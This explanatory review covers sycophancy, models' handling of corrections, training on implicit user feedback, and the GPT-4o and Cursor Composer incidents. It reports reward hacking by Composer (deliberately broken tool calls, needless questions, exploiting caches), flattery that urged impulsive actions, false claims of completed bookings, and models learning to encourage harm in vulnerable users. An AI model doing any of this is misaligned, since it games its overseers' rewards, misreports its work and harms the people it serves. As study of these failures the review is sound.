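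Instructions not to defer to the user also made models less willing to follow credible sources. In two small open models, Shapira and colleagues found the weights that contributed most to sycophancy and set 1,000 of them to zero. This reduced sycophancy and left general abilities largely intact, but the models also accepted fewer valid corrections from experts and reference works. The four recent models followed a user's mistaken belief about as often when only a private grader would see the answer as when the user would see it. This suggests they treat the user's claim as stronger evidence than it is, and are not merely trying to please.

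Ma and colleagues found the same trade-off when they trained models with DPO. Training a Llama model to resist pressure on fact-checking questions cut the rate at which it abandoned right answers by 33 points, but also cut its acceptance of valid evidence by 49–54 points. Training it only to accept evidence on mathematics problems made it accept evidence 15 points more often, but also abandon right answers 12 points more often.

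The obvious remedy is to train on both kinds of example. *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024) reports that this gave the best overall accuracy, while training only to resist destroyed models' ability to accept right answers. Ma and colleagues had less success. Training on both avoided the trade-off on three of four sets of questions for one Llama model, but on only one of four for Qwen3, which had resisted pressure fairly well before training. All their models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, so larger ones may separate the two behaviours better.

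A developer who tests only for firmness can miss the trade-off. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) acknowledges that a model would score well in two of the paper's three test settings if it never changed its answer.

The best recent results come from changing the procedure, without any training. Bui had Gemini models write down their main claims, the checks behind them and their confidence before reading the user's reply. If the user objected vaguely to a well-supported claim, the model kept the claim and asked for details, but if the objection was specific, the model investigated. The next table pools results from five models that had written reports or calculations. Simulated users wrongly criticised 75 sound ones and correctly criticised 25 flawed ones.

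| When the model recorded its claims | Sound work spoiled | Flawed work fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 55% | 96% |
| After reading the criticism | 45% | 96% |
| Before reading the criticism | 12% | 92% |

The timing matters because a model tends to write a record that agrees with criticism it has already read. The calculation for the two doses also works only if the 95% was set before the pharmacist spoke.

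Recording claims first did not help Gemini 4.0 Argon in this test. It spoiled none of its 15 sound pieces of work without a record, and one with a record. In reviews of computer code, however, the procedure reduced its rate of withdrawing correct judgements from about 9–10% to zero. Some smaller models did worse with a record on financial questions because they held on to wrong early guesses. Bui, who works at Google, tested only Gemini models, and the mistaken criticism was usually a brief objection without details, whereas a pharmacist's mistaken correction would often come with a plausible reason.

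### The safety objection

Allowing a model to discount corrections could make it harder to control. The objection has four steps:

1. Training can leave a model with a mistaken belief or aim that nobody has noticed.
2. The model's own checks may miss the mistake, so it can be highly confident while it is wrong.
3. A model that weighs corrections is moved least by those that contradict what it is most confident about.
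4. It will therefore tend to discount the correction it most needs.

The earlier results on calibration and hidden failures support the first two steps, and the third follows from arithmetic. If the assistant gives eight hours a probability of 99.9%, a correction from one pharmacist who is right 90% of the time lowers it only to 99.1%. It would take four such pharmacists, whose errors are independent, to change the answer. The missing features that Milli and colleagues describe also support the conclusion, because a missing feature that makes the assistant wrong also makes the pharmacist's correction look like a slip.

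One response is to keep the assistant uncertain about what people want. Milli and colleagues cite earlier work in which a robot's willingness to let a person switch it off depends on that uncertainty and on how rational the person is. But the robot becomes less uncertain as it learns, and in their own simulations it also became less obedient. If it has learned the wrong thing, it will therefore be less likely to accept the correction it needs.

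The assistant should not accept every correction, because the pharmacist can be wrong too. But questioning a factual claim differs from resisting an instruction to stop, so the assistant can stop and still maintain that eight hours was right. Stopping also usually does little harm. Suppose a wrong dose does 100 times as much harm as a short delay. Then holding the prescription is worthwhile whenever the chance that the pharmacist is right exceeds $1/101$, or about 1%. In the opening example that chance is 32%, so the assistant should hold the prescription even though it still favours eight hours.

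But the assistant should not make this calculation itself. If it were wrongly 99.99% sure, it would calculate only about a 0.1% chance that the pharmacist was right, and it would carry on. It must therefore stop when told to, however confident it is. It may still check who is giving the order. In Milli and colleagues' example, a self-driving car should let its owner take over in the snow but not let a child switch to manual driving by accident.

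### A correction that is also an order to stop

The distinction is less clear when an instruction rests on a disputed fact. Suppose the assistant is entering proposed doses for 30 patients, and the pharmacist writes, "Stop. This morning's kidney results are wrong." The assistant has matching results from a second laboratory, so her claim is probably false. If it tried to infer her wishes, it might reason that she would want it to continue if she knew about the second laboratory. But it would then be treating an order to stop as a factual question for it to settle. It should stop, tell her about the second set of results and let her decide whether to resume.

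Stopping can do harm too, because a patient with a serious infection may be due a dose within the hour. The hospital should therefore decide in advance who takes over the prescriptions when the assistant stops.

Suppose she adds, "Put them all on twelve hours." This is an order to act, and the assistant has evidence that following it would give some patients too little of the drug. It can decline to enter the new doses and refer the case to a second pharmacist, but it must not keep entering the old ones. The assistant may question any claim and sometimes refuse to act, but it may not continue an action she has objected to.

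Her correction may also become training data for the next version of the assistant. If the assistant could exclude corrections it considered wrong, it might exclude the ones needed to fix its own mistakes. The assistant should be able to attach the second laboratory's results to the record, but the pharmacist who reviews stored corrections before retraining should decide whether to use her correction.

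## Whether users' reactions are good enough to learn from

Most patients who use the hospital's assistant never rate its answers, but they do react to them by rephrasing the question, complaining, saying thanks, falling silent or leaving. Researchers call such reactions implicit feedback, because users don't intend them as ratings. Every conversation produces them without extra work, so they could relieve the shortage of expert feedback, but researchers disagree about whether a model can learn from them.

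### What a reaction can mean

Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback by Design*, interviewed 16 chatbot users about what they do when a conversation goes wrong. Half repeated or rephrased the request, often because this took less effort than explaining the problem. Some couldn't put the problem into words. If rephrasing failed, people started a new conversation, tried another chatbot or did the work themselves. A user who leaves a conversation may therefore have found the answer or given up.

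When users give no feedback, it is just as unclear whether the answer was good. Several participants accepted answers after a quick look at the general structure, which one called a "gut check". Another pasted in answers without reading them when short of time, and sometimes held back criticism while still learning the subject from the chatbot. Participants with little experience gave up especially often, because most of them didn't know they could correct a chatbot.

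Some signals of users' preferences don't depend on words. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) recorded the mouse movements of 59 crowd workers as they read chatbots' answers, and used webcams to track where they looked. Adding these signals to a reward model that had used only the text raised its accuracy in predicting people's preferences from 55% to 64%. But few patients would want a hospital to film their eyes, so most research uses what users type.

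### Extracting feedback from conversations

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, sorted users' replies into five categories:

- The user repeats or rephrases the request.
- The user points out a mistake and explains how to correct it.
- The user points out a mistake without correcting it.
- The user asks for something that the answer should have included.
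- The user thanks the model or confirms that the answer was right.

Silence and leaving are missing from the list because they leave no text to classify.

A researcher read 223 conversations from a public collection and found 101 pieces of feedback in 77 of them. Only 9 pieces were positive. This makes sense, because users may get a better answer by complaining but not by giving thanks.

To search a million conversations, the researchers gave a language model the five categories and asked it to copy out every passage that fitted one. A script then discarded any passage that did not appear in the user's messages. The hand-labelled conversations contained 101 real pieces of feedback. The model marked 134 passages in them, of which 58 (43%) were correct. The full search produced about 174,000 examples. At the same error rate, about 100,000 of these would not be feedback, though the researchers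 considered many of the model's mistakes debatable.

Estimates of how often users give feedback also vary widely. Sharma and colleagues cite a dataset in which fewer than 4% of about a million conversations contained feedback, compared with roughly 30% in the hand-labelled sample. The difference is probably partly because the sample excluded conversations with only one question and answer, where the user has no chance to react in words.

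### Gains on one benchmark and none on a harder one

Don-Yehiya and colleagues trained models on about 8,400 answers that users had praised. In a blind comparison, a human judge preferred the trained version of a 7-billion-parameter model to the untrained version 77% of the time. But the untrained version had not been trained to hold a conversation at all. GPT-4 preferred the model trained on praised answers to the untrained one 78% of the time, and it preferred a model trained on randomly chosen chats 75% of the time. Most of the gain therefore came from training on conversations of any kind rather than from the users' praise.

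Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) found in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* that requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, partly because some users were trying to make the model break its safety rules and praised it when it did. A model trained to earn praise would learn to comply with such requests.

Liu and colleagues therefore tested whether the content of complaints could improve a model. They took 20,000 requests whose first answers had drawn complaints and had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, write new answers. In one version they gave it only the original request, and in the other they added the first answer and the complaint. They then trained two 7-billion-parameter models, Vicuna and Mistral, to imitate the new answers. For comparison, they trained models on new answers to random requests, and used KTO to train models directly on users' praise and complaints.

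The table shows the results with requests from WildChat, a collection of everyday conversations with ChatGPT models. MT-Bench has 80 short questions, while WildBench has longer and more complex requests from real users. GPT-4 graded the answers to both, and higher scores are better.

| Training data | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
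| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Praise and complaints as labels (KTO) | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers to requests that drew complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| The same, written with the complaint in view | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Using the content of users' complaints gave the best scores on MT-Bench's short questions. On WildBench, a harder benchmark, it did worse than using random requests and left Vicuna below its starting score. Mistral improved a great deal even without the complaints because it was copying a stronger model. With requests from a second collection, LMSYS, the complaints helped only Vicuna on MT-Bench, and both models again scored lower on WildBench than they did with random requests.

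Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests state clearly what the user wants, and that a model that has learned to guess at unspoken wishes may follow such instructions less closely. They did not test this. Another possible explanation is that many complaints concerned mistakes GPT-4o-mini would not have made, since most of the original answers came from older and weaker models.

### The reply that automatic judges miss the improvement

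*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, by the researchers who developed the extraction method, responds that the feedback was useful and the evaluation was at fault. It compares revisions that a model wrote with and without a user's feedback, and separately checks whether each revision fixed the problem.

The researchers started with errors they had planted. Gemini 3 Flash took good answers to 500 difficult questions and made four faulty versions of each by reversing a cause and its effect, leaving out a crucial detail, swapping one name or number for another, or inverting a logical condition. It also wrote a short complaint about each error in the style of a hurried user. For real data, the researchers extracted complaints from 1,000 recorded conversations.

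Two models then revised the answers, with and without the feedback. Another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, checked whether each revision addressed the complaint. In a separate test, it compared the two revisions without seeing the complaint, as automatic judges usually do, and picked one as better. The last column covers only cases where the revision with feedback fixed the problem and the other did not, so a good judge should always pick the one with feedback.

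| Data | Model that revised | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback | Judge chose the fixed answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | Gemini 3 Flash | 86% | 96% | 55% |
| Planted errors | Qwen3-8B | 49% | 81% | 81% |
| Real complaints | Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% | 34% |
| Real complaints | Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% | 54% |

The paper's text and tables give different results for Qwen3-8B on planted errors. The text gives 43% and 78%, while the table here uses the figures from the paper's tables. Both sets of figures show a large improvement.

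Feedback that identified the problem without solving it raised the share of errors fixed by about 6 percentage points for Gemini and 17 for Qwen. Even telling the model only that it was wrong raised the share by 3 points for Gemini and 10 for Qwen.

The judge seems to have missed errors that were also hard for the revising model to find. When Gemini 3 Flash judged pairs of Qwen's revisions, it chose the right one 88% of the time if Qwen could fix the error without feedback, but only 72% of the time if Qwen had needed feedback. Revisions made without feedback also contained more changes of style, and a judge that overlooks the error may prefer the revision with better formatting. The problem does not affect every pairing of models. In a small test with revisions by GPT-OSS-20B, the judge chose the fixed answer 95% of the time.

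### How far the reply succeeds

The results on planted errors are good evidence that a complaint can help a model repair an answer, because the researchers knew what was wrong. The results on real complaints are much less certain. When people checked samples of the automatic verdicts on whether a revision had fixed the problem, their agreement with the verdicts was high for planted errors (kappa 0.81) but low for real complaints (kappa 0.24). All the real-data figures in the table depend on those verdicts, so some of the judge's apparent mistakes may have been correct choices between revisions that the automatic check had misclassified.

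The check also measured whether a revision did what the user asked, not whether the revised answer was correct. If a patient wrongly insists that the antibiotic is safe with alcohol, a revision that gives in would do better on this measure than one that politely disagrees. For real complaints, the researchers describe the measure as only an approximation.

Before the test, they also removed the complaints that Gemini 3 Flash classified as unlikely to improve the answer for other people asking the same question, which left 47.9%. A human reviewer agreed with 86% of a sample of these classifications. In the paper's example, someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. That helps with the person's next answer, but training on it could teach the model to leave out meat for everybody. Liu and colleagues describe no such filter, so personal preferences may account for some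 of their poor results.

Their own comparison partly supports the reply. A reward model that saw only the original WildChat request preferred the answer written with the complaint in view 9% of the time. When it could also see the complaint, this rose to 44%. Much of the new answer's disadvantage disappeared once the reward model knew what the user wanted, but the new answer still had no overall advantage.

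The reply doesn't overturn the training results, because its researchers revised answers without training a model on them, though they expect their findings to hold in training too. Other researchers do train on follow-up messages. For example, *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) uses self-distillation, which trains a model to give, without seeing the user's complaint, the answer it would have given after seeing it.

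### Learning from users every night

*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) tested what happens when a model keeps learning from its users for weeks. A program measured success, so bias in an automatic judge cannot explain the results.

The model was a version of Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters, small enough to run on a phone. It worked in WebShop, a simulated online shop, where it received a request, searched for a product and tried to buy it. Each day it attempted 30 new tasks, and a simulated user reacted to each attempt. A judge chose which attempts were good enough to train on, and overnight training made the model more likely to repeat them. The training also reused recent attempts chosen on earlier days. A test of 50 other tasks, scored from 0 to 100, then measured the model's performance.

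Kongsilp varied which judge chose the lessons. One judge had access to the true outcome, which a deployed system would not have. Another applied a fixed rule to the verdict that the simulated user meant to give, so it never misread a reaction. The model could also judge its own attempts, with or without the user's words. The last option was a reader, a separate small model that was given the request and the user's reaction but not the attempt. The reader stayed fixed during a run, so the shopping model's learning could not change how it was judged. Kongsilp built three versions of the reader.

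The table gives average exam scores, usually over five runs. Before training, the model scored about 13. The plain user reacted with fixed sentences that matched the outcome, and the realistic user could also be vague or polite about failures.

| Who chose the lessons | Simulated user | Score on day 14 | Score at the end of longer runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge that knew the true outcome | Plain | 63.2 | 61 after a year (one run) |
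| Fixed rule for the user's verdict | Plain | 41.6 | not tested |
| The model, without the user's words | Plain | 27.0 | not tested |
| The model, with the user's words | Plain | 23.1 | 5 after a year |
| Nobody (no training) | Plain | 14.2 | not tested |
| First reader | Plain | 39.7 | not tested |
| Second reader | Realistic | 22.5 | not tested |
| Third reader | Realistic | 45.1 | 14.7 after 60 days |

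Models that judged themselves improved quickly and then declined. By day 7, they averaged 55 without the user's reactions and 45 with them. By day 14, every run had fallen below its day-7 score, so a one-week test would have made self-judging look successful. None of the four designs for the weights that were trained overnight prevented the decline.

The fixed rule accepted no failures and very few successes. It produced zero to seven lessons per run in two weeks, and two of the five runs barely improved. The plain user reacted only to the outcome, so learning from users' verdicts was slow even under these favourable conditions.

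### When politeness passes for success

The realistic user caused a more serious problem. In one case, the user asked for men's loafers in size 6.5 for under $60, and the model bought nothing. The user thanked it warmly for trying and left. The second reader gave this reaction the highest possible score, so the failed attempt became a training example.

In three of the five runs with this reader, the model learned from one to three such failures on the first night. By the next day the scores in those runs had fallen to between 0 and 3, and they never recovered. The other two runs reached 55 and 57.

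A few bad lessons could do so much damage because there was only one main skill to learn. At first, the model completed a purchase in 19% of the exam tasks and usually ran out of steps in the rest. Successful training mostly taught it to finish buying, while lessons from attempts without a purchase taught it not to. The model then failed more often the next day, which led to more polite thanks for failures, and so to more bad lessons. In the three collapsed runs, 96–100% of lessons came from failed attempts.

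The third reader asks two questions before it accepts a reaction:

1. Is this a clear verdict on the result? Silence, sarcasm, reluctant acceptance and thanks for the effort don't count.
2. If so, how good does the user think the result is?

The model learns from an attempt only if the reader is sufficiently confident of both answers. "Perfect, exactly what I needed" passes, while "I guess that'll do" fails at the first question. On recorded reactions, the reader mistook 15.8% of polite complaints and give-ups for success with the second version, and 1.0% with the third. But the share of plain acceptances it recognised as approval also fell, from 70% to 59%.

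Four of the five runs with the new reader scored 53–60 on day 14, close to the 63 scored by runs that learned from the true outcome. The fifth fell to zero after learning from a single conversation on the first night in which the user politely gave up. Across all three readers, seven of 20 runs learned from a failure on the first night, and six of those seven finished between 0 and 3. None of the other 13 collapsed, although one never learned anything and scored 6.

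### When good lessons are too few

The four successful runs' scores fell to 36–44 by day 30 and 9–22 by day 60, even though at most 10% of their lessons came from failures. These runs received only about two lessons a day, compared with about 20 for runs that used the true outcome, because the reader rejected so many unclear reactions.

Kongsilp does not know why they declined. The nightly replay may have repeated the same few lessons too often. It held the latest 40 to 50 lessons, so at 20 new lessons a day each one would leave after two or three days, but at two a day it would stay for three weeks or more. The model might then overfit to a few old purchases. Kongsilp proposes limiting the judge that knows the true outcome to two lessons a day, which could separate a shortage of lessons from other causes.

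### When users cannot see the outcome

Kongsilp then moved the third reader to τ²-bench, a customer-service test in which an agent changes bookings and orders in a database. The simulated shoppers had known what the model bought, but these customers, played by Gemini 3 Flash, could see only the conversation and not the database. They often thanked the agent for work it had done wrongly or not at all. In one conversation, a customer asked the agent to cancel all their flights and then replied that everything was perfect, although the agent had not completed the task.

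The reader interpreted these reactions correctly, but 80% of the lessons it chose were failures. A 1.7-billion-parameter model completed 23% of exam tasks at the start and 4% after 30 days. The smaller model learned less from its customers, and its completion rate fell from 21% to 15%.

On airline tasks, users showed approval more often when the assistant failed. Before any training, the reader found approval after 6% of the successful conversations and 30% of the failed ones. At those rates, if a quarter of tasks succeed, only about 6% of the approved conversations would be successes. This may be partly because the right response to some airline requests was to refuse them. A hospital has the same problem when a patient wants antibiotics for a cold, because the patient may thank an assistant that agrees and complain about one that correctly refuses.

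Learning from the true outcome did not work well here either. The larger model's overall score fell from 23% to 13%, although its airline score rose from 28% to 35%. About three quarters of its lessons came from airline tasks, where it succeeded most often, and it got worse at telephone support, which it never practised. Its final overall score of 13% was higher than the 4% it reached when learning from customers, but with only three runs of each kind, the difference was not statistically significant. The gap was clearer on airline tasks, where every run that learned from the true outcome scored 35% and the runs that learned from customers averaged 2%.

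### What Kongsilp's results can support

All the users were simulated, and real users may be more or less polite. Kongsilp designed the realistic shopper, then built the third reader after seeing how the second had failed. The instructions for labelling the third reader's training data also included an example that closely matched the loafers case. The third reader's success in the shop is therefore not an independent test. The customer-service experiment used customers that Kongsilp had not designed, and it went badly.

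The models had only 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, far fewer than a hospital assistant would probably have. Larger models might judge their own work better and be less harmed by a few bad lessons. The shop also rewarded one simple habit, so a single night of training could produce or erase most of the possible improvement. Most conditions had three to five runs. Knowing the true outcome was also not the only thing that set that judge apart, because only the other judges let the model retry failed purchases and learn from the comparison.

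The paper has a single author, whose company paid for the work and owns the code. The data and code are public, so others can check the results. The study shows that this kind of collapse can happen, but not how often it would happen in practice. Repeating it with larger models and real users would be more useful than running the same simulation again.

### One revision or many rounds of training

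The favourable results come mostly from using a complaint to revise the answer it was about. The model can use the rest of the conversation to interpret the complaint, and if the user is wrong, the damage is usually limited to that conversation. But training a model on a mistaken complaint can change its answers to other users.

Repeated training adds the danger that a worse model produces worse lessons. On the retail tasks in Kongsilp's customer-service test, the reader found approval after 50% of successes and 6% of failures. Suppose an agent learns from every approved conversation. If it succeeds at 18% of its tasks, the share of its lessons that are successes is

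$$\frac{0.18 \times 0.50}{0.18 \times 0.50 + 0.82 \times 0.06} \approx 65\%.$$

If its success rate falls to 1%, the share drops to about 8%, even though the customers and the reader haven't changed. Feedback that was good enough at the start can therefore become mostly wrong after a few bad nights.

The kind of reaction also matters. The reply to Liu and colleagues tested complaints and excluded praise, while the collapses in Kongsilp's study came from mistaking thanks for proof of success. A complaint can point the model towards an error it can then check, but thanks gives it nothing specific and may only mean that the patient is polite.

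The hospital could safely let its assistant use a patient's complaint to reconsider the current answer, as long as the assistant does not simply give in. It should be much stricter about which reactions it uses for training. Patients can judge whether an explanation was clear, so the hospital could train on a definite verdict about that after someone has removed any personal wishes from it. It should not train on patients' thanks for a proposed dose unless a pharmacist has checked the dose. The hospital also can't rely on patients' reactions to test a new version, because patients may go on thanking an assistant that is getting worse.

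## What happened when products were trained on their users' behaviour

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT within days of releasing it. It had used users' reactions both to train the update and to help decide whether to release it, and it found that users can approve of a model that is getting worse. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, also trains its coding model on users' reactions and can release a new version every five hours. Both companies have published accounts of what went wrong, which show how such training works with real users, although each company chose what to disclose.

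### The flattering update to GPT-4o

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model at the time. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model's reinforcement learning combined several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users liked the answer. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes meant to make better use of memory and fresher data.

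Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down data probably added to the problem, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

A small shift in weights can be enough to cause this. Suppose a patient tells the hospital's assistant that she plans to double her dose to recover faster. One answer tells her plainly not to. Another praises her determination and mentions the risk at the end. Training scores each answer as

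$$R = (1-w)\,R_{\text{primary}} + w\,R_{\text{thumbs}},$$

where $w$ is the weight on users' reactions. Say the primary signal gives the plain answer 0.7 and the flattering one 0.6, while users' reactions give them 0.5 and 0.9. With $w = 0.1$, the plain answer wins by 0.68 to 0.63. With $w = 0.3$, it loses by 0.64 to 0.69, and training starts to reward flattery. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI's account does not give the real weights.

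The updated model did more than flatter people. By OpenAI's description, it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

Before release, the automated evaluations had looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI decided to trust the users' reactions over the testers' doubts, and later said this was "the wrong call".

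The A/B test could hardly have caught the problem. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, all of which reflect much the same user approval that the model had just learned to win. Researchers had described this mistake in 2019, when they called it perilous to evaluate a model with its own labellers.

OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. Late on Sunday, it changed the system prompt, the instructions given to the model before each conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to add sycophancy tests to the release process and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when A/B results are good. It also said it would give hands-on testing more weight, try some versions on volunteers first and announce even subtle changes.

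### What reporters found later

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It reports that users in the A/B test preferred the new version and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone warned that the new version was too eager to validate users and keep them talking. OpenAI's teams later concluded that training had given too much weight to conversations users liked. The explanation OpenAI published was less blunt and attributed the problem to several changes.

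The finding about daily visits casts doubt on one proposed remedy. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to giving too much weight to short-term feedback and said the company would weight long-term satisfaction heavily. If OpenAI measured long-term satisfaction by how often people return, the flattering version would have scored well on that measure too.

The rollback did not end the flattery either. OpenAI returned to a version from late March, one of the updates that its chief executive, Sam Altman, said had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. Returning to an earlier version would have undone improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

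GPT-5, which became the default model in August 2025, was less validating than the model it replaced, and outside experts judged it safer. Some users found it cold. In October, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included a 5% increase in daily users by the end of the year. So the commercial pressure to please users remained after the change.

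### A new coding model every five hours

Cursor first used this kind of training for Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, gives a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 if the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if the user rejects it, and 0 if the model suggests nothing. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, showing the suggestion earns on average

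$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25.$$

The model therefore does best by making no suggestion when $p$ is below 25%. Cursor collected users' reactions and released a new version every 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

Composer does larger jobs. It reads files, runs commands and changes code across a whole project. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described its training cycle:

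1. The editor records how users respond to the current version, and Cursor turns billions of tokens of these interactions into reward signals.
2. Training adjusts all the model's weights.
3. Cursor runs the new version on a set of tests to look for significant regressions.
4. If the results are good, Cursor releases it, and the cycle starts again.

The whole cycle takes about five hours. Speed matters because the method works best when users react to the same version that is being trained. Reactions to an older version make over-optimisation more likely.

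One of the tests, CursorBench, uses tasks from coding sessions by Cursor's own engineers. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), a typical task requires changes to 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two public benchmarks, and the instructions are shorter and vaguer. Cursor also uses it to measure code quality and how the model behaves during a session. Unlike the results of OpenAI's A/B test, these results don't depend on what users clicked.

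Cursor also ran an A/B test on Composer 1.5. Edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. Cursor reported these figures without the number of users or a margin of error. The training probably rewarded something close to the first two measures, so their improvement is stronger evidence that training changed users' reactions as intended than that it made the code better.

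Counting the edits that users keep is still better than counting all the edits they accept. GitHub originally optimised its coding assistant, Copilot, for the acceptance rate. In *The road to better completions*, GitHub says it realised that this could favour many short, simple suggestions, so it now also counts the characters that users accept and keep.

### Two ways to avoid a penalty

Jackson and colleagues report two cases where Composer improved its reward without helping users. The first involved tool calls, the commands the model uses to read files or run programs. Cursor had been discarding any example with an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make invalid calls when it was likely to fail at a task, which let it avoid the negative reward.

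Suppose a model would succeed at 60 of 100 tasks, with a reward of 1 for each success and −1 for each failure. Its average reward is 0.2. If it makes a broken tool call on each of the other 40 tasks and Cursor discards those examples, the average over the rest is 1, but users still have only 60 completed tasks. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

In the second case, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Some questions are useful, but because of a quirk in the reward, the incentive to ask never reversed. The share of responses with edits would have collapsed if Cursor had not changed the reward.

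Tab's designers deliberately left the same loophole in its reward, which is zero when Tab makes no suggestion. This makes sense because a user who is typing loses little when no suggestion appears. But Composer's user has asked for a change, and gets nothing done while answering needless questions. The hospital could create the same problem by leaving out of its training data every case that the assistant referred to a pharmacist. The assistant would then learn to refer every hard case, which would look like caution.

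### Whether real users expose reward hacking

Jackson and colleagues accept that reward hacking, where a model raises its score without doing what the developer wants, is a bigger risk with real users than in simulation, because the model can exploit any part of the system that collects and scores their reactions. But they argue that it is also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas real users need working code and will object if they don't get it, so each attempted hack alerts the developer to a problem.

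Their two examples don't really support this. Cursor discovered the needless questions by monitoring how often Composer made edits, and Jackson and colleagues do not say that users complained about either exploit.

Cursor has also found such exploits in simulated training. While training Composer 2 in simulation, the company noticed that the model had begun to leave long passages of reasoning in code comments or to use only the terminal, and it added rewards to correct this behaviour. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes two cleverer tricks that the company's monitoring tools found on artificial tasks. In one, the model recovered details of a deleted function from a leftover cache file. In the other, it decompiled Java code to reconstruct an interface.

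There is better evidence for the narrower claim that some tricks work only in a simulation. In Sequoia Capital's interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's Federico Cassano says that the model can sometimes detect that an environment is fake and then tries tricks to get a better reward. Training on real sessions removes the reward for tricks that work only in a simulation, but it also rewards any trick that works on the users themselves.

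Jackson and colleagues add that if the reward truly captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model by definition. That is correct, but reward hacking happens where the reward doesn't capture what users want.

Users quickly exposed the problem with GPT-4o through public complaints, even though thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and daily visits had favoured the model. A developer who trains on one kind of reaction therefore needs to look for complaints elsewhere.

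### When users can notice

Cursor's argument works best for mistakes that get in the user's way at once. The examples below are hypothetical.

| What the model does | The user's likely first reaction | When the user could find out |
|---|---|---|
| Writes code that doesn't run | Complains | Within minutes |
| Writes working code with a security flaw | Keeps the edit | After a review or an attack, perhaps months later |
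| Says it has booked a hotel when the booking failed | Says thanks | On arrival |
| Praises a poor business plan | Clicks thumbs-up | When the business fails |
| Proposes too low a dose of an antibiotic | Says thanks | After several days, and may blame the infection |

Only the first case in the table produces a useful signal before the next release. Most of Composer's users react within an hour, which fits a five-hour release cycle. A patient may not know for ten days that an antibiotic has failed. At five hours per release, there could be 48 newer versions of the model by then, the first of which would have been trained on the patient's initial thanks. Cursor expects feedback to become rarer as its models take on longer tasks, but also clearer, because users will judge a finished result.

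Some harm never shows up in user feedback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. People who believed that the chatbot understood them had little reason to click thumbs-down, and OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of distress. The reporters do not link these crises to the April update, which was in use for only a few days.

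### Learning which users to mislead

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on the approval of simulated users, some of whom would reward harmful answers. A company could not ethically run this experiment on real people.

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to be safe. In each round, the model talked to users played by another language model, which also rated the conversations from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They trained the model on these with KTO, the method for learning from yes-or-no marks, and used the new version in the next round.

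Harmful behaviour appeared in all four kinds of conversation within a few rounds. With users who wanted support for a destructive habit, the model learned to encourage drug use, theft or violence. With users who were unsure about trying something risky, it left out the dangers. It agreed with political opinions, however extreme. In the booking task, the tool always failed and the user couldn't see this, so the model learned to claim success or to talk the user out of the trip.

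Not everyone would reward such answers, so Williams and colleagues made most users in the first setting prefer good advice. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour with them and to behave properly with the rest. The background notes it received described the vulnerable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot.

To see why training leads to this result, suppose vulnerable users give encouragement a 9 and honest advice a 4, while everyone else gives them a 2 and a 7.

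| Strategy | Average rating with 2% vulnerable users |
|---|---|
| Encourage everyone | 2.14 |
| Advise everyone honestly | 6.94 |
| Encourage only the vulnerable users | 7.04 |

The third strategy earns the most, but only by 0.1 points. An A/B test comparing averages would show a slight improvement, or none distinguishable from chance.

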